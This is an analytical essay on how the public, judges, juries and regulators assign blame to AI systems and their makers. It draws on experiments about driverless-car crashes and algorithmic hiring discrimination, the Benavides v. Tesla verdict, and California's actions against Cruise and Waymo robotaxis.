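Blaming a machine could help or hurt parties other than its maker. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people on cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm, on the road, in medicine or in war. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they treated humans and machines alike. In the third study, blaming the human more led participants to blame the machine less, and vice versa.

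If people react to the triage system in the same way, proof that the software was faulty might reduce blame for a nurse who had made a separate mistake. But proof that a second nurse was careless would have the same effect, so this gives no reason to think that machines are especially good scapegoats. The human in these cases was also not the machine's maker, and a developer cannot so easily present a fault in its own product as somebody else's mistake.

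Blame should sometimes shift away from people as they become less involved in a harm. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed drivers and soldiers more than those who used a self-driving car or sent a robot soldier in their place. As the human became less involved, blame moved to other parties. This shift is not a distortion, because the passenger in a driverless taxi does not control it. Leichtmann and colleagues also found that people blamed each party according to its perceived duty and ability to prevent the harm. A shift towards the AI would be a distortion if the company still had as much control as before.

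Other experiments suggest that people would rather blame humans than AI. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to see the human as the cause and to blame them, even when the AI had done the same thing. They also saw the developer as a strong cause, which led them to attribute less to the person using the AI.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants imagined a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two teammates on a slider from 0 to 100.

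The human employee got between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. In one experiment, participants who imagined being the employee took 59 points when they worked with an AI and 48 when they worked with a colleague. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act on its own, and in the experiment that measured this belief, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind they saw in the AI did not help explain the effect, although perceived mind was what mattered to Joo's participants.

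Nyilasy and colleagues call the effect a positive side effect of using AI because it makes a responsibility gap less likely, but they also warn that it could lead to unfair blame. The warning matters more here, because nothing in the story suggested that the employee was at fault, and an employee who takes the blame for a system someone else built is close to being a moral crumple zone. The slider did not let participants blame the bank or the company that had supplied the AI, so the experiments did not measure whether AI's makers escape blame.

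### How far the method explains the conflict

These are the studies in which people judged both the AI and its maker and the researchers compared the two:

| Study | Scale | What differed | Responsibility of the AI | Responsibility of its maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, real incidents | Shared | How much of a mind participants saw | Higher | Lower for the company |
| Joo, children's videos | Shared | Whether the AI had a personality | Higher | Lower for the company, on weak evidence |
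| Hou and colleagues | Ranking | Wording of general articles | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Joo, vaccines and news | Separate | Whether the AI had a personality | Higher | No fall |
| Lima and colleagues | Separate | Reasons participants gave | Higher if they stressed the AI's role | Slightly higher for the developer |
| Petersen and Almor | Separate | Grammar of the story | Depended on experience | Similar averages, but lower in their model |
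| Mello and colleagues | Ratings of several parties | How responsible participants held the AI | Higher | Lower for the company |

Differences in method explain much of the conflict. In Joo's study, participants gave the company a smaller role only when they had to divide 100% among the parties. Lima and colleagues never used a fixed total, and they found that people who stressed the AI's role did not blame developers less. The ranking study also fits this explanation. One party can move up a ranking only if another moves down, but the wording did not move the AI up, so no other party had to move down. Petersen and Almor's model is an exception, although their own averages do not support it. The home-assistant study could be another exception.

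This is still not proof, because Joo changed the stories and the list of parties along with the scale. A better experiment would use one story and randomly assign people to four groups, with or without a personality for the AI and with a shared or a separate scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Joo's study of children's videos, it would need about 135 people in each of the two groups that used percentages, whereas Joo had 101 in both groups together.

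So far, there is reasonable evidence that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, and some evidence that the company's share of the blame then shrinks a little. There is no good evidence that people become less angry with the company. This should reassure an agency that can sanction the developer for its own conduct. It is less reassuring where a court divides damages by percentage, because a smaller share means a smaller payment unless the jury also awards more in total.

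### Damages and votes instead of ratings

Participants' ratings have no consequences for themselves or anyone else. Lima and colleagues suggest studying what people do after an AI system fails them, and Nyilasy and colleagues want to know whether people who feel responsible report errors, accept sanctions or compensate victims. The outcomes that matter most for the displacement claim are how much companies pay and which rules the public supports.

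A mock trial could measure how much the developer and the hospital would pay. Researchers would show every jury the same evidence about the waiting-room death but give the triage system a name and a personality in half the trials. Each jury would set the award and each party's share of it. Suppose that juries in the plain version award $100,000 and assign 80% to the developer and the hospital, which together pay $80,000. If naming the system cuts their share to 70% but anger raises the award to $130,000, they pay $91,000. If the award stays at $100,000, they pay $70,000, which is $10,000 less than in the plain version. A study that recorded only percentages could not distinguish these two results.

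Nguyen and colleagues' mock jury came close to this. Their jurors divided fault differently once they knew that software cannot legally bear any, so a future experiment should also vary whether jurors are told this. Jurors might blame the software freely on a questionnaire, but when a judge tells them that someone has to pay, they might shift its share to the developer or deduct it from the family's compensation.

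Petition signatures and donations would test whether blaming an AI weakens support for regulating its makers. After reading one of the two accounts, participants could choose whether to sign a real petition for a law that made developers liable, or whether to give part of their participation fee to a group campaigning for it. If people who read about the named system signed and gave less often, the system's personality would have weakened public support for holding the developer liable, and legislators would notice. If they signed as often while blaming the software more, legislators could focus on what people want the law to do rather than on whom they say they are angry with.

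## Does public blame match the harm done?

Petitions and verdicts can show legislators how angry people are and what they want done. Whether legislators should treat that anger as a guide depends on whether people get angrier as the harm gets worse and direct their anger at those who could have prevented it. Psychologists have tested this mostly with car crashes, because they can keep the death the same and change only who was driving.

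### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In some cars, a human and a machine share the driving. Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving while a human watches the road, whereas Toyota's Guardian monitors the road while a human drives. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described fatal crashes in such cars to American participants. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved from 0 to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that designed it.

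When only the backup driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by 64 points in the first study. It made no reliable difference whether the culprit was a human or a machine. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
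| Second | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| Third | 389 | Dilemmas in which the car would hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| Fifth | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

Having a human in the car also reduced blame for the machine. In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and killed a pedestrian, but 59.5 when it made the same mistake and a human supervisor failed to correct it. A company could therefore protect its reputation by putting a supervisor in the driver's seat, in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, even if the supervisor rarely prevented a crash.

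Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers after such crashes, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. They point out that American car makers largely escaped liability for injuries before the 1960s because people blamed bad driving, and that car makers built cars that protected people in a crash only after legislation forced them to. This history is a good reason not to rely on juries alone. But in the fifth study, which had the most representative sample, people blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine, which is weak evidence that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers.

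### When only one of them makes a mistake

Peng Liu and Yong Du seem to have found the opposite. They described crashes of partly automated cars caused by either the automation or the human driver. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer for a crash the automation caused more than they blamed a driver for a crash the driver caused. When the automation was the cause, they also thought the victim should get more compensation and judged the crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed.

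Awad and colleagues mostly compared two culprits in the same crash, while Liu and Du compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a human. Someone could consistently think that a machine failing alone is worse than a driver failing alone, and that a supervisor who ignores a failing machine is worse still. But the different comparisons can't explain the whole conflict, because Awad and colleagues also described crashes with a single culprit and found no reliable difference between human and machine.

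The wording of the scenarios may explain some of the remaining difference in blame. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) points out that Liu and Du attributed the automation's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". People may be more forgiving of inattentiveness because most drivers have been inattentive at some time, whereas a malfunction sounds like a defective product.

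Zhang and colleagues showed 206 British participants six traffic situations, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half read that an experienced human was driving, and half that an automated system was. The wording was otherwise the same, and both drivers were described as having "an impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the automated system more in five of the six situations. They blamed the human more in the sixth, where the car drove around a stopped bus and pedestrians stepped out from in front of the bus.

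The researchers suspected that people expect a human to guess that passengers getting off a bus may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster to a surprise. They tested this on another 200 people by varying how much warning the driver had. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. Participants blamed the human more when there were warning signs and the machine more when there were few, but the effect was small.

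If people base blame on what they think a driver could have done, they are considering something relevant, but they can be wrong about what machines can do. People who don't realize that a car can be trained to slow down near stopped buses may blame a company too little when it has the data to do this and doesn't bother. Someone who expects a car to stop instantly may blame its maker for a crash that no brakes could have prevented.

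Zhang and colleagues also found that participants' prior opinions of automated cars had almost no correlation with blame, whereas trust in the car after the incident depended heavily on them. This suggests that participants were judging the incident and not just expressing dislike of the technology.

### First impressions and the severity of the crash

People may also change their minds as they learn more. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 people a vague account of a collision that injured someone. Participants rated a driverless car's blame at 64.0 out of 100 and a human taxi driver's at 59.8. They then learned five more things, such as whether the driver or car could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. A regulator who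 waited for the facts might therefore find a smaller gap between blame for driverless cars and blame for human drivers than in the first day's comments.

The taxi company, however, got more blame when the car was driverless (68.4 points) than when a human was driving (34.8). This seems reasonable, since a company can change how all its driverless cars behave but has less control over an employee on the road. It is harder to justify giving the injured person more blame after a collision with a driverless car (26.3 points) than after one with a human-driven car (20.9).

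People also sometimes blame those who had no control. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4% of undergraduate participants blamed the driver even when the car was fully automated, though some of them may have assumed that the driver could have taken over. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, by contrast, 396 participants assigned little blame to the user of a fully automated car and a lot to its manufacturer and the government.

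The evidence that blame rises with severity is mixed. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study blamed the automated system more than the human only if there was a collision, even though the car made the same manoeuvre in the near miss. The severity of the crash made no difference to how the 396 participants blamed each type of vehicle, though they blamed the government more for severe crashes. A regulator who waits for public anger is therefore likely to overlook near misses, which can reveal the same faults as fatal crashes before anyone dies.

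### When the driverless car did nothing wrong

In three experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked about crashes caused by someone other than the driver or carmaker being judged. Participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car. The researchers' explanation is that a driverless car attracts attention, so people more readily imagine what it might have done to avoid the crash.

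*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) describes a driving-simulator experiment that supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, another car clearly caused a crash. Participants who had been driving blamed the other car, while those whose car had been driving itself blamed their own.

Lawyers can use this tendency. In December 2017, a motorcyclist in San Francisco collided with a self-driving General Motors car that had begun to change lanes and then moved back. Police found the motorcyclist solely at fault, but the motorcyclist sued anyway, and General Motors settled. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a human had been driving. After almost any crash, they argue, an expert witness can find a few lines of code that would have prevented it. The same expert could have found thousands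 of other possible improvements before the crash, and no company could have made them all.

Asking what the car could have done is still sensible. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) gives the example of a driverless car that meets another vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane. The driverless car has the right of way, but pulling over could save lives. The article also describes a hypothetical driverless car that crashes twice as often as human drivers, though every crash can be proved in court to be someone else's fault. Such a car would be dangerous despite being blameless. If De Freitas and colleagues are right, the public's mistake is to ask what could have prevented a crash mainly when the car has no driver, whereas a safety agency should ask this about every car.

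### When an algorithm discriminates

People seem to react less strongly to discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues described companies whose hiring disadvantaged women. They told some participants that a person had made the decisions and others that an algorithm had. Those who read about the algorithm were less outraged, held the company less responsible, and were less likely to find it legally liable.

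Bigman and colleagues attribute this to motive. People assume that a manager who keeps rejecting women is prejudiced, but they see less prejudice in software. For the same reason, they give less praise when software does good, and a company's reputation improved less when its algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. Lima and colleagues found that people blamed developers and deployers more when an AI's decisions were discriminatory. That is compatible with Bigman and colleagues' explanation, because the comparison was with other decisions by an AI. People can be angrier about a sexist algorithm than about a merely inaccurate one and still less angry than they would be at a sexist manager.

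On Strawson's account, some of this difference is appropriate, since the software has no ill will to resent. But it doesn't follow that the company deserves less blame. The company could have checked whether the software rejected women more often than equally qualified men, and a rejected applicant loses the job with or without ill will. American employment law can make an employer liable for a selection test that disproportionately excludes women, even if nobody intended it to. Jurors who look for a prejudiced person may let off a company that the law would hold liable.

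Software can also do much more harm than one prejudiced manager. Suppose the manager wrongly rejects 20 women a year. If 500 companies use software that makes the same mistakes, it will wrongly reject 10,000. Each woman sees only her own rejection, and she has no manager's remarks to report.

### Intentions and outcomes

César Hidalgo and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both crashes and discrimination. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), they wrote dozens of scenarios and had some people judge a version in which a human acted and others a version in which a machine did the same thing. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. One can write the claim as:

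wrongness = a + b × intention + c × harm

People give more weight to intention when they judge humans and more weight to harm when they judge machines. They partly excuse a driver who hits a pedestrian by accident, because the driver meant no harm, but they don't make the same allowance for a driverless car. Discrimination by a manager seems worse than the same list of rejections produced by software, because the manager appears to have a bad intention.

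The claim describes an average tendency, and some experiments fit it badly. When only one driver made a mistake, Awad and colleagues' participants blamed humans and machines about equally. In Zhang and colleagues' bus scenario, people blamed the human more than the machine for the same outcome because they expected more foresight from a human. When Stojilović and colleagues tested the role of intention directly, evidence that the crash was intentional added 11.9 points of blame for a human driver and 5.8 for a driverless car. Hidalgo and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but Stojilović and colleagues called it negligible, and participants still took the car's apparent intention into account.

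If people judged machines mainly by outcomes, they should be much angrier about software that wrongly rejects 10,000 women than about software that wrongly rejects 20. Bigman and colleagues did not test this, because they compared humans with algorithms. The answer would matter a great deal to a regulator, because the strongest reason to worry about biased software is how many people it can affect.

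None of these comparisons alone shows which reaction is correct. If people blame a driverless car more than a human driver, they may be too hard on the car or too easy on the driver. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the public may have become too used to ordinary crashes.

### Do judges do better?

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges, who know the law and have seen many crashes, treat similar cases alike. They surveyed 967 judges, nearly all of them American trial judges, at training conferences. In every case, a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver's eyes or a driverless car's sensors. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

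Some judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and looking at her phone. Others decided how much the taxi company should pay for pain and suffering after it had accepted full liability.

| Judges' decision | Driverless taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault for the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi | 67% | 51% |
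| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The nine-point difference in fault could decide a case. In the states where these judges worked, a pedestrian who is more than 50% at fault gets nothing. If she had lost $10,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, while one who put 43% on it would award her nothing.

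A judge might defend the difference in fault by arguing that a company has time to test its software, while a driver has only a moment to react. The difference in damages is harder to defend, because the injury was the same and the company had to pay in both versions. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined the driverless taxi hitting the pedestrian at a higher speed, since human drivers often brake at the last moment. They consider bias the more likely explanation. But many judges declined to name a sum, and the median award was the same in both versions.

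The driver's name, like automation, was an irrelevant detail that may have influenced the judges. In versions that named the human driver, judges put 39% of the fault on Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie. The difference between Bonnie's share and the driverless taxi's was small enough to be due to chance.

### What juries might do, and what one did

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when a human should have been watching the road. Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to be too harsh, but they are mainly concerned with cars that drive themselves, where there is no inattentive driver to blame.

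Marchant and Bazzi base their prediction on earlier product cases and research on jurors. They expect jurors to be suspicious of an unfamiliar technology and to think in hindsight that the company should have foreseen the crash. Jurors may be especially harsh on a company that weighed the cost of a safety feature. In 1999, a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion over a fuel tank fire that burned a car's passengers. The jurors had seen an old memo in which an engineer compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. In experiments, mock jurors punished companies more if they had done such an analysis than if they had not, which gives companies a reason not to study their own risks.

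Jurors may be more forgiving of a manufacturer if its cars are much safer overall or if it followed a recognised safety standard. They also tend to look at the number of accidents and ignore how much activity produced them. In one study, they judged a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips to be no more reckless than one with two in 50,000. A small fleet with few crashes may therefore seem safer than it is.

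*Benavides v. Tesla* allows a limited check on both predictions. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

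Like participants in Awad and colleagues' experiments, the jury blamed the human more when both human and car had failed. But it also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages nearly five times its share of the compensation. This supports Marchant and Bazzi, who thought punitive damages would be the greatest liability risk for manufacturers and warned companies not to exaggerate how safe their cars were. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla complained that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Participants in Awad and colleagues' studies read only about the crash, whereas these jurors also heard how the company had promoted its product.

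Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. In July, the Chamber and other business groups urged the court to overturn the verdict, partly because they thought it would require car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The court could therefore uphold the jury's finding of fault but reduce the punitive damages.

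### A regulator who listens only to outrage

Suppose a transport agency can investigate ten incidents a year and chooses those that attract the most complaints. If the experiments are a good guide, it will investigate too many crashes in which somebody else hit a driverless car. It will investigate too few in which a distracted human was supposed to be supervising the car, because the public will already blame that person. An agency that chose employment discrimination cases the same way would pursue prejudiced managers and miss biased software.

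Companies could also learn to avoid outrage without reducing harm. For example, an employer with a prejudiced manager could train software on that manager's past decisions and let it reject the women the manager would have rejected. If Bigman and colleagues are right, the public would be less angry with the employer, and a regulator guided by public anger would reward the employer for the change.

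Outrage still provides some information. Participants usually blamed drivers more when they had made a mistake, and blamed them less when they had tried to prevent the crash. Complaints can therefore help an agency decide where to look, as complaints about refused insurance cover can, but the agency should also reserve some investigations for serious harms and near misses that nobody has complained about.

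### What real cases could show

Almost all of this evidence comes from people reading short invented stories. To find out how far it applies to real crashes, researchers would need a large set of crashes involving driverless, partly automated and ordinary cars. Investigators who had not seen the press coverage would rate how severe each crash was and how easily the car or its driver could have avoided it. Researchers could then compare these ratings with complaints, news coverage and payments to victims. For crashes that led to a payment, a simple model would be:

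log(payment) = a + b × severity + c × avoidability + d × automation

Here automation is 1 for a driverless car and 0 for an ordinary one. If victims of equally severe and equally avoidable crashes get the same compensation from both kinds of car, d is zero. If payments after driverless crashes are 29% higher, as the judges' awards were on average, d is about 0.25. Partly automated cars would need a separate term, because the experiments suggest that their makers may pay less when there is a driver to blame.

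The ratings would have to come from independent investigators. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman warns against trusting companies' own accounts of who was to blame, some of which are written by their legal departments. Koopman thinks insurers may be more consistent when two vehicles collide, but has doubts about their findings when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

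Payments are hard to study because companies often settle in secret, as General Motors did with the motorcyclist. Regulators could require companies to report settlements confidentially. Verdicts are public, and Electrek counts dozens of pending cases similar to *Benavides*. But cases that reach a jury are unusual. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, and companies will probably settle many of the cases they expect to anger a jury most.

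For discrimination, researchers could measure how often software and human recruiters wrongly reject women by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. They could then compare complaints per thousand wrongful rejections between employers that use software and those that use human recruiters. Applicants often don't know whether a person or a program rejected them, so some employers would have to tell them. If women who knew that software had rejected them complained less often than women rejected by a person, that would be much better evidence than a questionnaire that people react less strongly to discrimination by software.

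## Driverless cars: public anger, crash data and regulators' decisions

Nobody has yet assembled the crash records needed to test those experiments properly. California has restricted two robotaxi companies, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, after incidents that alarmed the public. The public's complaints, the regulator's stated reasons and the record of harm did not always match. Comparing them helps show whether acting on public alarm makes AI safer.

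### The Cruise collision

Many people in San Francisco disliked Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, before its worst accident. Its cars stalled in traffic and got in the way of fire engines, and protesters disabled some of them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had the company halve its fleet.

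The accident that ended Cruise's service happened on 2 October 2023:

1. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco, and drove off.
2. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too.
3. The robotaxi stopped. Its software mistook the collision for an impact from the side and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.
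4. Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the accident.
5. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It gave two reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The woman survived with serious injuries. The human driver caused the accident and fled, but most of the anger went to Cruise, whose robotaxi was the second vehicle involved. Reports still tend to begin with the robotaxi. For example, Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, recalls that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and mentions the other vehicle only in passing.

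The first impact would not have justified the suspension. The robotaxi had very little time to react. A cautious driver might have slowed on seeing a woman in the next lane, but many human drivers would have hit her too.

The dragging is a much better reason for taking the cars off the road. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally know it and stay put. Every Cruise car ran similar software, so any of them might have done the same after a similar collision. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. If the dragging had been the only problem, the DMV could have let the cars return after testing the new software.

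The dispute over what Cruise disclosed is harder to resolve. The DMV said the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise had told them verbally that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Koopman, however, describes an attempted public cover-up. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal case that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

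Even by the law firm's account, Cruise let a regulator leave a meeting without knowing the most important fact about the accident. The DMV relied on companies to describe what their cars had done, so it had reason to doubt Cruise's reports on other incidents. That doubt justified suspending the whole service for longer than it would take to fix the software.

Shortly before the accident, Cruise claimed that its cars had had about two-thirds fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in the city. The figure may have been right, but a million miles is too few to draw strong conclusions about severe injuries, and the DMV could not learn from it what the cars would do with a person trapped underneath. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both permits. General Motors stopped paying for robotaxis in December 2024.

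### Gridlock in San Francisco

Waymo became the main target of complaints after Cruise left. On July 4, 2026, gridlock involving its robotaxis in San Francisco led to demands for tougher rules. The state utilities commission, which authorises paid rides, still let the company expand in mid-August. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reports that the decision covered more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego.

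Waymo's crash statistics did not measure the gridlock people complained about. If a line of stopped cars delays an ambulance for ten minutes, a patient may die without appearing in any crash record. To judge whether the anger was justified, regulators would need to know how long robotaxis blocked streets, how often they delayed emergency vehicles, and how human drivers affected traffic on the same night.

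### The freeway incidents of 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The trouble that led to the ban a year later started in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incursions into construction zones around Phoenix | Waymo's safety committee began a review on 20 April |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide; the DMV imposed restrictions |
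| June | – | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| Late July | – | Freeway rides gradually resumed after a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more | The DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | – | Waymo filed two more recalls |

The Washington Times (2026) took the spring figures from a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The autumn figures come from recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

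The public had mostly seen videos. In May, passenger Elliot Slade posted one from a Waymo that had driven through cones while police sirens sounded. Slade said he "felt utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On 6 November, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Brian Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car, and that the clip circulated widely before the DMV's decision became public on 17 November.

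The DMV gave a different main reason. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. The filmed encounter with the highway patrol also contributed to the decision.

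Publicity may have hastened the order. The incidents in closed lanes had resumed at the start of October, but the order did not take effect until five days after the clip was filmed. Still, the DMV's main reason did not depend on the clip. Waymo had described a fault, changed the software and returned to the freeways, and its cars had then made the same kind of mistake. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn.

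The order was also narrower than the one against Cruise. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order restricted Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing. The company could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. In April, the DMV had adopted new rules that it described as its most comprehensive yet in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

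Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California had no power over the last three, so the order affected service well beyond the state.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two new recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for the second fault on 6 November. According to Rivers, each recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo still had no permanent remedy for the first fault and could only keep the cars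 off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has not said when it will decide.

NHTSA is looking into another repair that may have failed. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after the update. Regulators should therefore be slower to accept a software update as proof that a fault has been fixed.

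### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's newest comparison covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives these results:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |

Waymo did the analysis itself. The comparison for minor injuries also depends on an estimate of how many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. The comparison for serious injuries is less prone to this error because those crashes are harder to miss, but they are also rare, so chance affects the results more.

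Sataua gives no confidence intervals, but an example shows how wide they could be. Suppose Waymo's cars had 3 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which comparable human drivers would have had 60, a reduction of 95%. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%. In an earlier paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, which covered 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 85%, with an interval from 39% to 99%. The evidence has become much stronger as the fleet has driven further.

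The earlier paper compared only surface-street driving. The 270 million miles must also be mostly surface-street driving, because public freeway service began in November 2025, ran in only a few areas and stopped in May. Even a very precise fleet average would therefore be weak evidence about freeway driving.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles. Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than humans to expand. By Waymo's figures, robotaxis may already be close to that for serious injuries, since a 95% reduction means one such crash where human drivers would have twenty.

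### Do crashes count if someone else was at fault?

Some supporters of robotaxis think safety figures should count only the crashes that the robotaxi caused. They argue that a company should not lose public trust when a human runs into its car. They also argue that the cars' sensors now record enough to settle who was at fault, and that there would be far fewer crashes if every car were a robotaxi that never caused one.

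Koopman objects that a crash injures people no matter who caused it. In one case, a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding. The crash injured a person in each vehicle, and the company said the other driver was mostly at fault. That may be right legally, but the turn was still dangerous. In another case, two robotaxis hit the same vehicle during a single tow, and the company blamed the way the tow truck was pulling it. The company later recalled its software to fix the problem.

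He also worries that if a company's main safety figure leaves out crashes caused by others, the company has less reason to teach its cars to avoid other people's mistakes. It could also settle a lawsuit without admitting fault and keep the crash out of its figures. In the Cruise case, blaming only the first cause would put the whole accident down to the driver who fled and overlook the dragging.

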